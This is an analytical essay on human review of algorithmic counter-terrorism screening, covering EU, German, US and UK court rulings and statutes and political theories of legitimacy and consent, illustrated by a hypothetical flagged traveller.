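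An agency could measure how well reviewers work by adding invented test files to their queue. Real suspects are too rare for this, because an officer would see only four or five among 500 real alerts and might never learn which they were. If she referred 80 of 100 invented suspects, the agency could be fairly confident that she would refer between 71% and 87% of similar ones. Invented files on innocent travellers would show how often she refers people without good reason. The agency could then give her the results, since feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants, and publish them as the kind of evidence Green asks for.

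The test's value depends on the quality of the invented files. Officers may learn to recognise them, and the agency must make sure that no invented suspect ends up on a real watchlist. The people who write the files also share their colleagues' ideas about what terrorists and innocent travellers look like. If none of them thinks of someone like Mara, who bought a late ticket home after nursing her father, an officer can pass every test and still misjudge her.

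## What courts and laws require of the human decision

The main rulings and statutes on automated decisions require a person to check the machine's output, but they rarely require an agency to test how well its reviewers do this. They differ on what the reviewer must know and whether the affected person can find out what happened. Many exempt national security, which covers much of counter-terrorism.

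### From a single alert to everyone's phone records

Long before it ruled on algorithms, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether a state could act on an alert without examining it. Spain had refused entry to two Algerian men, both married to Spanish citizens, solely because Germany had entered alerts against them in a shared European database. In *Commission v Spain* (2006), the Court held that Spain should first have checked whether either man was a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat. Biltgen (2024), a judge at the Court, notes in a speech on automated decisions that the alerts came without reasons.

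*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned a French law that let the state make telephone and internet companies run algorithms over all their customers' traffic and location data to look for signs of terrorism. The Court allowed such searches only while a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable (paragraph 177). A court or an independent body must be able to review the decision to search and issue a binding ruling (paragraph 179).

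Under paragraph 182, every positive result needs an "individual re-examination by non-automated means" before the state takes a measure that harms the person, because automated analysis always produces some errors. The Court's example of such a measure is collecting someone's phone data in real time, so even a move to closer surveillance requires a human check first.

The Court did not describe what the check should involve, so an official who only confirmed that the data matched the criteria could claim to have re-examined the case. The ruling is more specific about what people must be told. Under paragraph 191, the state must publish general information about the analysis. If it identifies someone in order to look more closely, it must notify that person once this would no longer endanger its work.

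### What a passenger's reviewer must do

The CJEU said much more about reviewers in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case that a Belgian human rights group brought against the EU's rules on passenger records. Suppose Mara is landing in Brussels instead of Toronto, on a flight from outside the EU.

A program may compare her booking with databases of people and objects the authorities are looking for, or with criteria set in advance. If it finds a match, staff at the national passenger information unit must review her case themselves. Under paragraph 204, they may not pass her on to the police or other authorities unless they have something that can support a reasonable suspicion that she is involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court did not set a numerical threshold for "reasonable suspicion", but an alert that gives her a 1 in 112 chance of being a real suspect would hardly be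 enough by itself.

The authority that receives Mara's case also may not act against her solely because of the automated result. If the program and the reviewer disagree, paragraph 208 requires the authority to give preference to the reviewer's result "where applicable". A reviewer who clears Mara therefore has real power over what happens to her. The rule protects her less if the reviewer wrongly agrees with the program, because the authority then has two results against her.

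The Court also required that the criteria target people who might reasonably be suspected, and that they not put people at a particular disadvantage because of characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion, even if the wording is neutral (paragraphs 197 and 198). Age is not on the directive's list of forbidden criteria, so the condition that Mara is under 35 might be allowed. The condition about the region she visited is more doubtful, because it could mostly affect people whose families come from there.

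Under paragraph 200, criteria must take account of "exonerating" as well as "incriminating" circumstances. A rule about long stays abroad might, for example, exempt people who make the same trip every year. This would not help Mara, because no booking contains the reason for her trip. Officials must also use their experience of false positives to revise the criteria (paragraph 201), which they can do only if someone tells them how earlier cases ended.

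States must give reviewers clear and objective criteria, keep records of each check and provide enough staff and resources for the review (paragraphs 180 and 205 to 207). The staffing requirement addresses workload, one of the main reasons for hasty approvals. However, the Court did not set a minimum time for a review, require reviewers to look for information outside the booking, or require states to measure how many innocent people their reviewers clear.

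*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), a response from the digital rights network EDRi, criticised the Court for acknowledging a high rate of wrong matches without setting any standard of precision. The criticism is fair, but minimum standards for the human review would be easier to enforce, because confirmed terrorists are too rare for a reliable test of precision.

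The ruling gives people some control over whether to search at all, the choice that Robbins thinks states too often skip. A state may screen everyone who flies into or out of the EU, but it may screen all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. The decision to screen them all must be temporary and open to binding review. Without such a threat, the state must limit screening within the EU to particular routes, travel patterns or airports and keep checking that its reasons still hold (paragraphs 171 to 174).

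### The bar on self-learning systems

In paragraph 194, the Court held that the requirement to set criteria "in advance" rules out machine learning that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". It explained in paragraph 195 that it may be impossible to understand why such a program produced a match, which could make the human review redundant and leave the passenger unable to challenge the result in court.

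This resembles Robbins's dilemma about explanation, but the Court's wording does not make clear how much machine learning it prohibits. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, calls the passage "rather ambiguous" and suggests that agencies may be able to use machine learning to set criteria under very strict conditions.

A program that adjusts its own weights after every flight clearly violates the rule. If a program only suggests patterns, and analysts study them, reject the bad ones and write the rest down as ordinary conditions, people have set the criteria in advance and can explain any match. A model that learns from past records and then stays fixed is harder to judge. It may satisfy paragraph 194 because it no longer changes without review, but if nobody can understand how it reaches its results, it creates the problem described in paragraph 195. The Court's reasons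 therefore support a broader restriction than its wording strictly requires.

### What the passenger can find out

If the Belgian authorities act against Mara, they must make sure she can understand how the criteria and the program work, so that she can decide whether to go to court. They need not show her the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure (paragraph 210). If she does go to court, both the judge and Mara must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, though Mara's access can be limited where state security is at stake (paragraph 211).

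That exception could easily cover most terrorism cases. The Court limited such secrecy in an earlier case, *ZZ* (2013), after Britain refused to admit a French and Algerian citizen on security grounds. It held that a state may withhold evidence but must tell the person at least the essence of the grounds. For Mara, the essence might be that she had spent four months in a certain region for no known reason, which she could answer with a letter from her father's hospital. If the authorities told her only that she was a security risk, she would not know what to send.

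People can use these rights only if they know that someone has acted against them. Saul, the UN expert whose recommendations appear below, points out that people often do not know border authorities have profiled them.

### A reason to search

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police use software to combine their databases and search them for connections. Hesse already had such a system, built on software from the American company Palantir. The Court held that both laws violated people's right to control information about themselves, because they let police run these analyses without requiring a sufficiently specific danger.

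The threshold depends on what the software can do. Police need more justification to analyse many kinds of data about many people with complex methods than to analyse a small amount of data in a simple way. The judges saw a particular danger in systems that learn, because these can develop patterns of suspicion that no officer devised. They also noted that officers may struggle to trace how such a system reached its results.

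Under this approach, the most important human decision comes before any alert. An officer must have a reason to start the analysis, which protects innocent people by making searches less frequent. The CJEU accepts that a state may screen every passenger from outside the EU without suspecting any of them, and it relies much more on the people who review the matches. The two courts were considering different kinds of data, so their rulings don't directly conflict. But a search of a whole population flags so many innocent people that a limit on starting searches protects more of them than a careful reviewer can.

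Hesse's parliament passed a revised law in 2023, and Bavaria adopted its own rules on police data analysis in 2024.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed statutory account of what a human overseer needs. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include programs that assess whether someone entering the EU poses a security risk. Developers must design them so that the people in charge can:

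- understand the system's abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles cover much of the minimum common to accounts of meaningful human control.

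However, Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each result, so a supervisor on the loop might satisfy it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate for policing or border control.

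The Act's preamble also excludes programs that only execute rules written entirely by people, so the Act might not cover the system in Mara's scenario. It would cover a learned model, but the CJEU's ruling on passenger records restricted the use of such models in passenger screening. The human review of Mara's alert therefore depends on the passenger directive, and Article 14 of the Act might add nothing to the directive's requirements.

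Few of these duties apply in late 2026. Article 14 was due to apply to border and police systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed this to 2 December 2027. Many systems that public authorities already use have until 2030 to comply. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime, but it does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. An older EU directive on police data also restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

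The rule's reach depends on what "solely" means. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned ordinary data protection law, not policing, but by the same reasoning an agency could not avoid the rule by having an official sign whatever the program recommends.

De Cooman's article on the *SCHUFA* case examines a side effect of the AI Act. If a person effectively oversees each decision before it is made, the decision is no longer solely automated. The affected person then loses the right to information that comes with solely automated decisions and has to rely on the AI Act's right to an explanation instead. Better control by officials could therefore change what a citizen is entitled to know.

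Article 2 of the EU's 2024 AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A system that an intelligence service shares with ordinary police for criminal investigations is therefore still covered. The Council of Europe's AI convention, also from 2024, has a wider exemption. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, provided these activities comply with international law, including human rights law. National defence is outside the convention entirely.

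### The American no-fly cases

American law puts more emphasis on the standard for listing someone than on the program that produces the name. Officials may add a person to the terrorist watchlist if they have a reasonable suspicion, based on information they can state and rational inferences from it, that the person is involved in terrorism. A hunch is not enough, although official guidance leaked in 2014 told officials they did not need concrete facts. The no-fly list has stricter criteria, such as posing a threat to an aircraft.

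A person who reviews listings can make mistakes even when no algorithm is involved. In 2004, an FBI agent misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list. She sued in 2006 but did not learn about the mistake until the case went to trial in 2013. Asking the agent for his reasons would have revealed immediately that he had none for listing her.

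Travellers used to have almost no way to prompt that question. When they complained to the government, it would neither confirm nor deny that they were on the list. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal court in Oregon held that this violated the constitutional right to due process. The judge found a high risk of error, because officials applied a low standard of evidence and heard only one side. She ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs that they were on the list, give them reasons they could respond to, and let them submit evidence.

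Since the government changed its procedure in 2015, American citizens and permanent residents can learn whether they are on the no-fly list and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons. In some cases the government gives no reasons, citing national security. A federal appeals court upheld the new procedure in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), so *Latif* has not given travellers a right to see the evidence. The change does not help most foreigners, or people on the wider watchlist who can still board a plane.

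In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents had offered to take him off the no-fly list if he became an informant. After he sued, the government removed him, promised not to relist him based on the information it then had, and argued that this ended the case. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the case could continue, because the government had not shown that it would not list him again for doing the same things in future. The Court did not decide what notice or reasons the government owes people on the list, though the case is sometimes mentioned alongside *Latif*.

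The ruling matters for control because an agency can use its power to reverse a decision to avoid explaining it. If it quietly removes a name whenever someone sues, it never has to defend its reasons in court, and the error behind the listing may remain in the system and affect the next person.

Specific American rules on AI have a weaker basis than these rulings. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security, which any president can revoke. It treated classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist as a "high-impact" use if the result could affect that person's liberty or right to enter the country. Agencies had to assess the risks, train operators and guard against excessive reliance on the system. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies.

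The Trump administration's rules for federal agencies, issued in April 2025, also require human oversight of high-impact AI and a way to appeal decisions made with it. They do not apply to national security systems. The rules might therefore cover an airport screening program but not an intelligence agency's program for finding the same people.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a version of the disputed phrase into law by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In principle, organisations can no longer avoid the rules on automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. But the Act also relaxed the general restriction on automated decisions, so organisations can make more of them without a person if they offer safeguards. Its main data protection rules took effect in February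 2026.

If British police make a significant decision about someone automatically, they must normally inform the person and allow them to respond, challenge the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The police can withhold these safeguards to protect an investigation or national security, but they must then reconsider the decision themselves as soon as practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person may never know about the decision, so the reviewer has to look for any innocent explanation without hearing from them.

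A weaker test applies to the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an officer could have stopped a listing but never opened the file, the decision might still not count as entirely automated. The Act lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement for the police, so they could make that standard stricter or looser without a new statute.

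### Who reviews, with what information and what power

The table compares the rules as they would apply to an alert.

| Rule | Who reviews | With what information | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, phone data (*La Quadrature du Net*) | A person, not further specified | Not specified | Must re-examine before any harmful measure |
| EU, passengers (*Ligue des droits humains*) | Passenger unit staff, then the authority that acts | The match and written review criteria | Must drop the case without reasonable suspicion |
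| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Trained staff with authority | The system's abilities and limits | Can disregard, reverse or stop |
| US no-fly list | Security officials, and again if the traveller complains | Intelligence, plus the traveller's reply | Can refuse or remove a listing |
| UK police | Someone meaningfully involved | The person's reply, unless the police withhold notice | Can change the decision |
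| UK intelligence services | Anyone with an opportunity to influence the decision | Not specified | Can accept, reject or influence |

Most of the rules give the reviewer enough power to help Mara, but not enough information. Under the AI Act, her reviewer would learn about the program but nothing about her father. The passenger ruling would provide good criteria for judging her file, but the file does not mention him. Only the rules that let the traveller reply bring in facts that neither the program nor the agency had. Those are also the rules that governments most often suspend for national security, and they usually apply after the person has missed the flight.

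### The case for exempting national security

Governments have serious reasons for wanting exemptions. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, so many governments do not think the EU should regulate their intelligence services. Governments also want to keep their screening criteria secret, because a terrorist who knew that booking less than two days before a flight attracted attention would book earlier. The CJEU accepts this reason when it allows authorities to withhold the criteria from passengers.

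Governments can also argue that intelligence services already have specialised overseers, such as judges with security clearance, and that an ordinary AI regulator would lack the access and expertise. Human rights law still constrains agencies that are exempt from the AI Act. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required "end-to-end safeguards" for bulk interception, including independent authorisation at the outset.

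Ben Saul, the UN's independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, says in Baroni's interview *UN Special Rapporteur Ben Saul* (2026) that the AI Act is "otherwise quite good" but that its exemptions remove some of the most dangerous uses of AI from effective regulation. Just Security observes that the law in general seems to impose fewer constraints when the risk to human rights is more severe. Privacy International goes further and argues that governments should not deploy AI for counter-terrorism until they have shown that they can comply with human rights law.

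The need for secrecy justifies withholding certain facts from certain people, which is much less than a full exemption. Training a reviewer, logging overrides or having two people confirm a face match reveals nothing to a terrorist. An agency could carry out every duty in Article 14 in secret and report only to an overseer with clearance. McKendrick sees real benefits in predictive AI, but defends its use on the condition that states regulate it well.

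The constitutional argument is stronger because it concerns who should make the rules. But it is a reason for each government to write its own equivalent rules, not to go without them. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the CJEU also limited how far the argument reaches, and identical searches may fall under different rules depending on whether a company or a state agency runs them. EU law still applies when a state makes companies process data for national security (paragraph 99). It does not apply when the state's own agencies collect the data directly for that purpose, without imposing any duty on companies (paragraph 103).

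### What the UN expert asked for and what states agreed

Saul launched a position paper on AI and counter-terrorism at the UN in October 2025. According to his summary for Baroni, the paper calls for specific legal frameworks, effective human control and oversight, and algorithms that people can understand well enough to complain and seek a remedy. States and companies should examine the risks to human rights from a system's development through to its use. Independent bodies should have the power, money and expertise to monitor even secret uses.

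As quoted in Just Security, the paper describes the AI Act as part of a promising international approach, "as long as excessive exceptions" for security, policing and borders are avoided. The UN Human Rights Council's *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026), a note for a discussion of the paper in March 2026, also calls on states to reject such exemptions. The discussion panel included the legal director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In June, the office of Saul, the UN Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, followed up with a separate paper, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026).

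Saul's recommendations are not binding, and his demand for "effective human control" leaves open most of the questions that the courts had to settle, such as whether someone must check every alert. His emphasis on remedies is more useful, because remedies would give reviewers the information they most often lack.

States had a chance to adopt some of these ideas in July 2026, when the UN General Assembly reviewed its Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy. They had agreed on the original strategy by consensus in 2006, and one of its four pillars is respect for human rights and the rule of law, according to the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *United Nations Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. In 2026 they voted instead, with 140 states in favour and three against, according to Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India*.

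The U.N. counterterrorism review renewed the 2023 text, which had already encouraged states to make more use of AI and other digital technologies against terrorism, without substantive change. *What's Next After U.N. Counterterrorism Review Failed to Deliver Reform* (Kimari, Alexion and Homstad, 2026) criticised the review for again leaving human rights protections weak. Governments that wanted tougher language on terrorists' own use of technology were also disappointed. Herald Globe's *India demands political will for CCIT adoption at UN* reports that India's ambassador regretted the failure to agree on language about terrorists' use of AI, drones and encrypted communications.

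## Legitimacy and the consent of citizens

A court can find a screening programme lawful without settling what gives the state the right to run it. Legitimacy in the normative sense is a state's right to rule. *Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons, 1999) describes it as an exclusive right to impose binding duties on people, to have them obey, and to coerce those who disobey. Officers rely on this right when they stop Mara at the airport and make her answer questions, which a stranger would have no right to do.

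### Belief, law and justice

Many social scientists instead use "legitimacy" in a descriptive sense, in which a state is legitimate to the extent that its people believe it has the right to rule. That belief can be mistaken. Before 2013, few Americans objected to the National Security Agency's collection of their phone records, because few knew about it. Their trust was real, but it could hardly have given the agency a right to do something they had never heard of.

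Simmons objects that if legitimacy is understood descriptively, as a matter of what people believe about the state, a state could increase it by indoctrinating them. A judgement about legitimacy should also concern the state and its rights, whereas a survey of attitudes mainly describes the people who answer it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that beliefs are an especially poor guide to the legitimacy of automated decisions, because automated systems look objective, outsiders can seldom inspect them, and people stop questioning institutions they deal with every day. Beliefs still matter in practice, since a government that loses public support may have to change course.

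*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) calls legality a necessary but not sufficient condition of legitimacy. A 2014 Saudi law treated calls for atheism as terrorism. An official who put an atheist on a watchlist under it would have acted lawfully, but Saudi citizens had no vote on the law and could not remove the people who made it. Conversely, an American appeals court held in 2015 that the bulk collection of phone records was unlawful because it went beyond what Congress had authorised, yet few people would conclude that the United States had lost its right to rule.

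A legitimate state can also act unjustly. The United States wronged Rahinah Ibrahim when an agent's mistake on a form put her on the no-fly list, but it did not lose its authority over everyone else as a result. A junta that had recently seized power might act justly in stopping a real bomber at the border after a fair check, but it would still have no right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of someone who would manage a friend's money better than the friend does but is not entitled to take it over.

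Even a properly enacted law can be unjust. Miller, Henschke and Feltes (2021), in *Counter-Terrorism*, describe statutes passed since 2001 that punish people at an early stage of preparing an attack. If such a law defines preparation vaguely, it may apply to people who have only read or said something, such as a student who downloads terrorist magazines for his thesis.

### Why a useful programme may lack authority over someone

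Simmons separates justifying a state from establishing its legitimacy, two tasks that philosophers often conflate. To justify a state is to show, against an anarchist, that a state of that kind is morally acceptable and better than having none. To establish its legitimacy is to show that it has a right over particular people. He compares the state to a business. Even a company that is honest, efficient and good for the town is not entitled to sign people up against their will and bill them. Because a state's legitimacy depends on its dealings with each person, it can be legitimate for some of its subjects and not for others.

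Showing that passenger screening prevents attacks would help to justify it, but on Simmons's view this would not explain why the state may impose the screening on Mara.

Immanuel Kant held that people cannot enjoy their rights securely without a state, so everyone has a duty to live under one. Simmons replies that a single person who stays out but respects other people's rights poses little threat to a society that is already secure. This reply works less well for counter-terrorism, because the people a screening programme is meant to find would opt out if they could. But Simmons also allows a state to protect its willing members from attack, even by acting against people over whom it has no authority. Such self-defence might justify asking a flagged traveller a few questions, but it would be a poor basis for keeping her off planes, since she is almost certainly innocent.

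### Consent, spoken and unspoken

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives the classic account of how a state acquires rights over people. Locke writes that people are by nature free and equal, so nobody can be "subjected to the political power of another, without his own consent". But hardly anyone has expressly agreed to join a state, so Locke adds that people can consent tacitly. Anyone who enjoys some part of a government's territory, even by travelling freely on the highway, agrees to obey its laws while there. Justice Harvard's lecture guide *Consenting Adults* applies this to taxes: people who choose to live in a society tacitly accept the tax laws its majority passes.

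David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), denied that staying in one's country is a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from one day's wages to the next cannot simply leave. Hume compares him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who would have to jump into the sea to escape the captain's rule. Hume adds that most people think they owe allegiance because of where they were born, and that it would be absurd to infer that they chose something they believe they had no choice about.

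Mara is in much the same position. She had little choice about being screened, although the Canadian government could say that she accepted it when she bought her ticket. Her home is in Toronto, every airline that could take her there must send in her data, and she can't reasonably be expected to live abroad permanently to avoid the check. A tourist who could holiday elsewhere has more choice than a citizen returning home.

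Consent must also be informed. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people cannot consent to a system they do not know is in use, and that many would not understand it even if they knew about it. They conclude that consent can legitimate some low-stakes automated decisions, where people can easily go without the service, but is unsuitable when the stakes are high. By this standard, consent is clearly unsuitable for travel bans and surveillance.

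Simmons agrees that Locke's account of tacit consent fails, but he keeps the principle that a state must have had some morally significant dealings with each person before it may command them. By this strict standard, even fairly decent states probably lack full authority over many of their residents, whether or not they use algorithms. On Simmons's view, then, a state that uses secret algorithms may have had little legitimacy to lose. Anyone who argues that such algorithms make a state lose its legitimacy needs a standard that ordinary democracies can meet but would fail if they used secret data analysis.

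### What people could reasonably accept

One such standard, hypothetical consent, is based on what people would have good reason to accept, whether or not they have agreed to it. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate when the state uses it under a constitution whose essentials, in words Simmons quotes, "all reasonable citizens as free and equal might reasonably be expected to endorse". Simmons objects that hypothetical consent draws its appeal from real choice but doesn't give anyone a choice.

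*Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* (Nagel, 1987) treats legitimacy as the problem of justifying coercive institutions to the people who have to live under them. A good justification can still fail to persuade unreasonable people. Nagel thinks government would be paralysed if every policy had to rest on grounds that nobody subject to it could reasonably reject, because reasonable people disagree about defence, health care and much else. His less strict requirement is that those who use state power must be ready to submit their reasons to criticism and able to show other people the basis of their belief, so that "they have what you have" and can judge for themselves. Religious revelation fails this test because nobody can pass a revelation on to someone else.

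Nagel was writing about moral and religious disagreement, but his test also helps distinguish some cases in intelligence work. When a minister says that secret evidence justifies a flight ban, citizens are in some ways like people told of a revelation, who can only choose whether to believe it. Unlike a revelation, however, the evidence exists in a form that others, such as a judge with clearance, could examine. A score from a model that nobody understands is harder to defend, because even the officials do not know the reasons for it. They could still publish the model's results on test cases as evidence that anyone can assess, but a good record does not justify an individual ban.

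Such tests also leave much undecided. Stone and Mittelstadt note that Rawls meant his test to apply to constitutional essentials, and that reasonable people will disagree about matters such as how many false positives to accept in return for fewer misses. Reasonable citizens share no principle that settles, for example, how many innocent travellers an agency may interview for each suspect it finds.

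### Authorisation by vote

Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about settling such questions through democratic authorisation. In their view, power is objectionable because some people decide for others, and democracy addresses this by giving everyone equal influence. Citizens do not need to vote on every technical detail. Legislatures already decide who may sell insurance and under what rules, and let insurers set individual premiums. Similarly, a parliament could decide which passengers an agency may screen, with what data and with what consequences, and leave the scenarios to analysts.

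The arrangement fails if important choices move to someone voters never authorised. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, which gave its maker influence over who stayed in jail before trial. A border agency that bought a ready-made "terrorist risk" score would give the vendor similar power, because the vendor would in effect have defined "terrorist" by choosing the training cases.

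No democracy achieves the ideal of equal influence, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy of this kind as a matter of degree. This makes it possible to ask how much a secret programme reduces a state's legitimacy without first showing that the state was fully legitimate.

### Robbins and Henschke's argument

Robbins and Henschke build on this democratic idea and on the social contract tradition. Their argument, which they wrote after Snowden's revelations, runs roughly as follows:

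1. A liberal democratic state acts in its citizens' name and must represent their will.
2. If it stops doing so, citizens must be able to withdraw their support.
3. Citizens cannot know when to withdraw support if they do not know what the state is doing.
4. Bulk data analysis lets the state learn far more about its citizens while they learn no more about the state.
5. Secret data analysis therefore undermines representation, and with it the state's legitimacy.

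They call the gap described in the fourth step an "informational deficit" and propose transparency as the remedy. They value transparency as a means to representation, and would limit it where full disclosure would endanger security.

The claim that a state must represent its citizens' will is easier to defend if it means that citizens must be able to authorise what the state does and hold it to account, which is close to Stone and Mittelstadt's standard. Citizens have no single will on most policies, and many have no opinion about how to filter passenger data. Elected representatives are also sometimes right to resist the majority, for example when it wants to strip an unpopular group of its rights.

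"Withdrawing support" is ambiguous as well. Voters can dismiss a government but not the state, and a surveillance programme may continue under successive governments. Citizens mostly need the power to change or end the programme. Americans showed they could do this in 2015, when Congress passed the USA Freedom Act and stopped the National Security Agency from collecting phone records in bulk. The episode supports Robbins and Henschke, because the change came only after a contractor broke the law to tell the public about it.

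It also suggests that their conclusion is too broad. Americans had been unable to judge the phone records programme, but they could still judge their government's taxes, wars and schools. The secrecy weakened the authority behind that programme. Showing that it weakened the state's right to rule in general would require evidence that the secrecy spread much further, or that the secret power was great enough to distort everything else, for instance because officials used it against their political opponents.

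The argument depends on whether citizens know enough to judge how the state uses its data, rather than simply on whether the state knows more than they do. A tax office knows more about citizens than they know about it, and few people find this undemocratic. If the state deleted half its data, the gap in knowledge would narrow, but citizens would understand no better what it did with the rest.

Artificial intelligence matters less here than one might expect. Citizens cannot judge Mara's scenario while it is secret, just as they cannot judge a learned model. The government could publish the scenario, but it cannot publish a learned rule that nobody can read. For a learned model, it could still disclose what the program is for, which data it uses and how often it errs.

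### Consenting to a programme without its details

People often consent to a kind of activity without knowing its details. A patient can agree to an operation without a description of every incision, provided the surgeon explains its purpose, the main risks and the alternatives. Citizens can likewise consent to a kind of secret programme even if, as governments will argue, they could not be told its particulars without revealing them to terrorists.

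For passenger screening, the equivalent would be which travellers and data the program covers, what can happen to someone it flags, who checks the result and roughly how often it is wrong. Mara could accept all that without learning that a last-minute ticket counts against her, but other details might well change her mind. If the scenarios singled out Muslims without naming them, a public that had agreed to "checks for suspicious travel patterns" would not have agreed to this. A government that wants to keep its criteria secret can solve this problem by publicly ruling out such criteria in advance, so that citizens know what the secret ones cannot include.

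Robbins and Henschke add that citizens cannot consent without some idea of how well a programme works. If people knew that bulk collection would have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001 (which many experts dispute), they might decide it was worth the loss of privacy. But agencies may not know how well their programmes work either, because terrorists are so rare. A government could then ask citizens to consent only to an experiment, and would have to admit the uncertainty and report the results later.

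Not every citizen has to be told everything. Robbins and Henschke accept that representatives may receive the information on the public's behalf, and they mention the American court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. That court is a doubtful example of representation, because its judges are unelected and their task is to apply the law, not to judge what the public would accept. Legislators are better placed, but secrecy can limit what they do with the information. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how their government had interpreted the Patriot Act, but he was not free to tell them what he meant. His constituents therefore could not act on what he knew. Representation by a few cleared people works only if they can stop a programme themselves or tell the public enough for voters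 to react.

### The Dutch referendum of 2018

Dutch voters had an unusual chance to vote on a surveillance law. The Intelligence and Security Services Act of 2017 allowed the country's services to intercept cable traffic in bulk, subject to approval by a minister and a new independent committee. Opponents, who called it the "dragnet law", collected enough signatures to force an advisory referendum, held on 21 March 2018. About 49.4% voted against the law and 46.5% in favour, while 4% cast blank votes. Turnout was about 51.5%, so roughly a quarter of the electorate voted against the law and slightly fewer voted for it.

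The government kept the law, which took effect on 1 May, but made concessions. It promised that interception would be as targeted as possible, that a minister would have to renew permission each year to store unexamined data, and that the services would assess foreign partners before sharing data with them. Parliament later added similar changes to the law. It also abolished the advisory referendum in July 2018, although the governing parties had agreed to do so in 2017, before the referendum on the law.

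The vote is good evidence that citizens can judge a type of programme without knowing its operational details. They debated who could be intercepted, how long the services could keep the data and who would get it, and none of this required a list of targets. The vote is weaker evidence of what the Dutch people wanted. Someone who voted no might have objected to all bulk interception or only to sharing data with foreign services, and the ballot did not record which.

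Whether the government acted legitimately depends on the standard applied. If citizens must be able to withdraw support from a particular programme, a government that keeps the programme after losing the vote does not fully meet the standard. If it is enough that an elected parliament authorised the law and that voters could replace that parliament, the government acted legitimately. The second standard is more plausible for a vote that everyone knew was advisory. Even so, the result gave the government a strong reason to explain itself and to change the law, and it did both to some extent.

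### When the majority consents for a minority

If a clear majority had voted yes, Locke would say that the losers were bound too. He argues in the *Second Treatise of Government* that each person who joins a society agrees to accept the decisions of its majority, because a society that needed everyone's agreement for every act would collapse immediately. The majority's authority therefore comes from an earlier, unanimous agreement. If Hume is right that most people never made such an agreement, majority rule needs another justification, and equal influence is the obvious candidate.

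Equal votes are less reassuring when screening burdens some citizens more than others. Suppose the border program issues its 10,000 false alerts among 10 million travellers, 500,000 of whom belong to a minority whose families come from the region named in the scenario. If 6,000 of the false alerts fall on this minority, 1.2% of its innocent members are flagged, compared with about 0.04% of everyone else. A member of the minority is then about 28 times as likely to face a false alert. The other travellers can vote for more screening knowing that the minority will face most of the questioning.

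An unequal burden can still be legitimate. Speed cameras burden drivers and not pedestrians, and voters may approve them anyway. But drivers can slow down, and there are enough of them to defend their interests at an election. People cannot change where their parents were born, and a small minority may lose every vote on the subject. Nagel asks what people could reasonably reject, and members of the minority would have good grounds to reject the scenario if another caught about as many suspects and spread the false alerts more evenly. They would have weaker grounds if there were no such alternative and an alert led only to a brief look at existing records.

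Simmons would go further and deny that other people's consent can make the state legitimate towards those who withheld theirs. The state could then be legitimate towards most of its citizens but illegitimate towards the few affected by its alerts. Even if one rejects this view, a majority vote can authorise a screening programme but cannot by itself justify how the programme distributes its mistakes. That requires limits the majority may not remove, such as the European rule against criteria that put an ethnic or religious group at a particular disadvantage.

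### People who never had a vote

Many of the people these programs search are not citizens of the state that runs them. SKYNET scored phones in Pakistan, whose people had no vote in American elections. Robbins and Henschke offer these people little, because their argument concerns what a state does in its citizens' name. They propose, among other things, that agencies audit bulk data and remove what belongs to citizens. An agency that did this perfectly could satisfy its own public while still searching everyone else.

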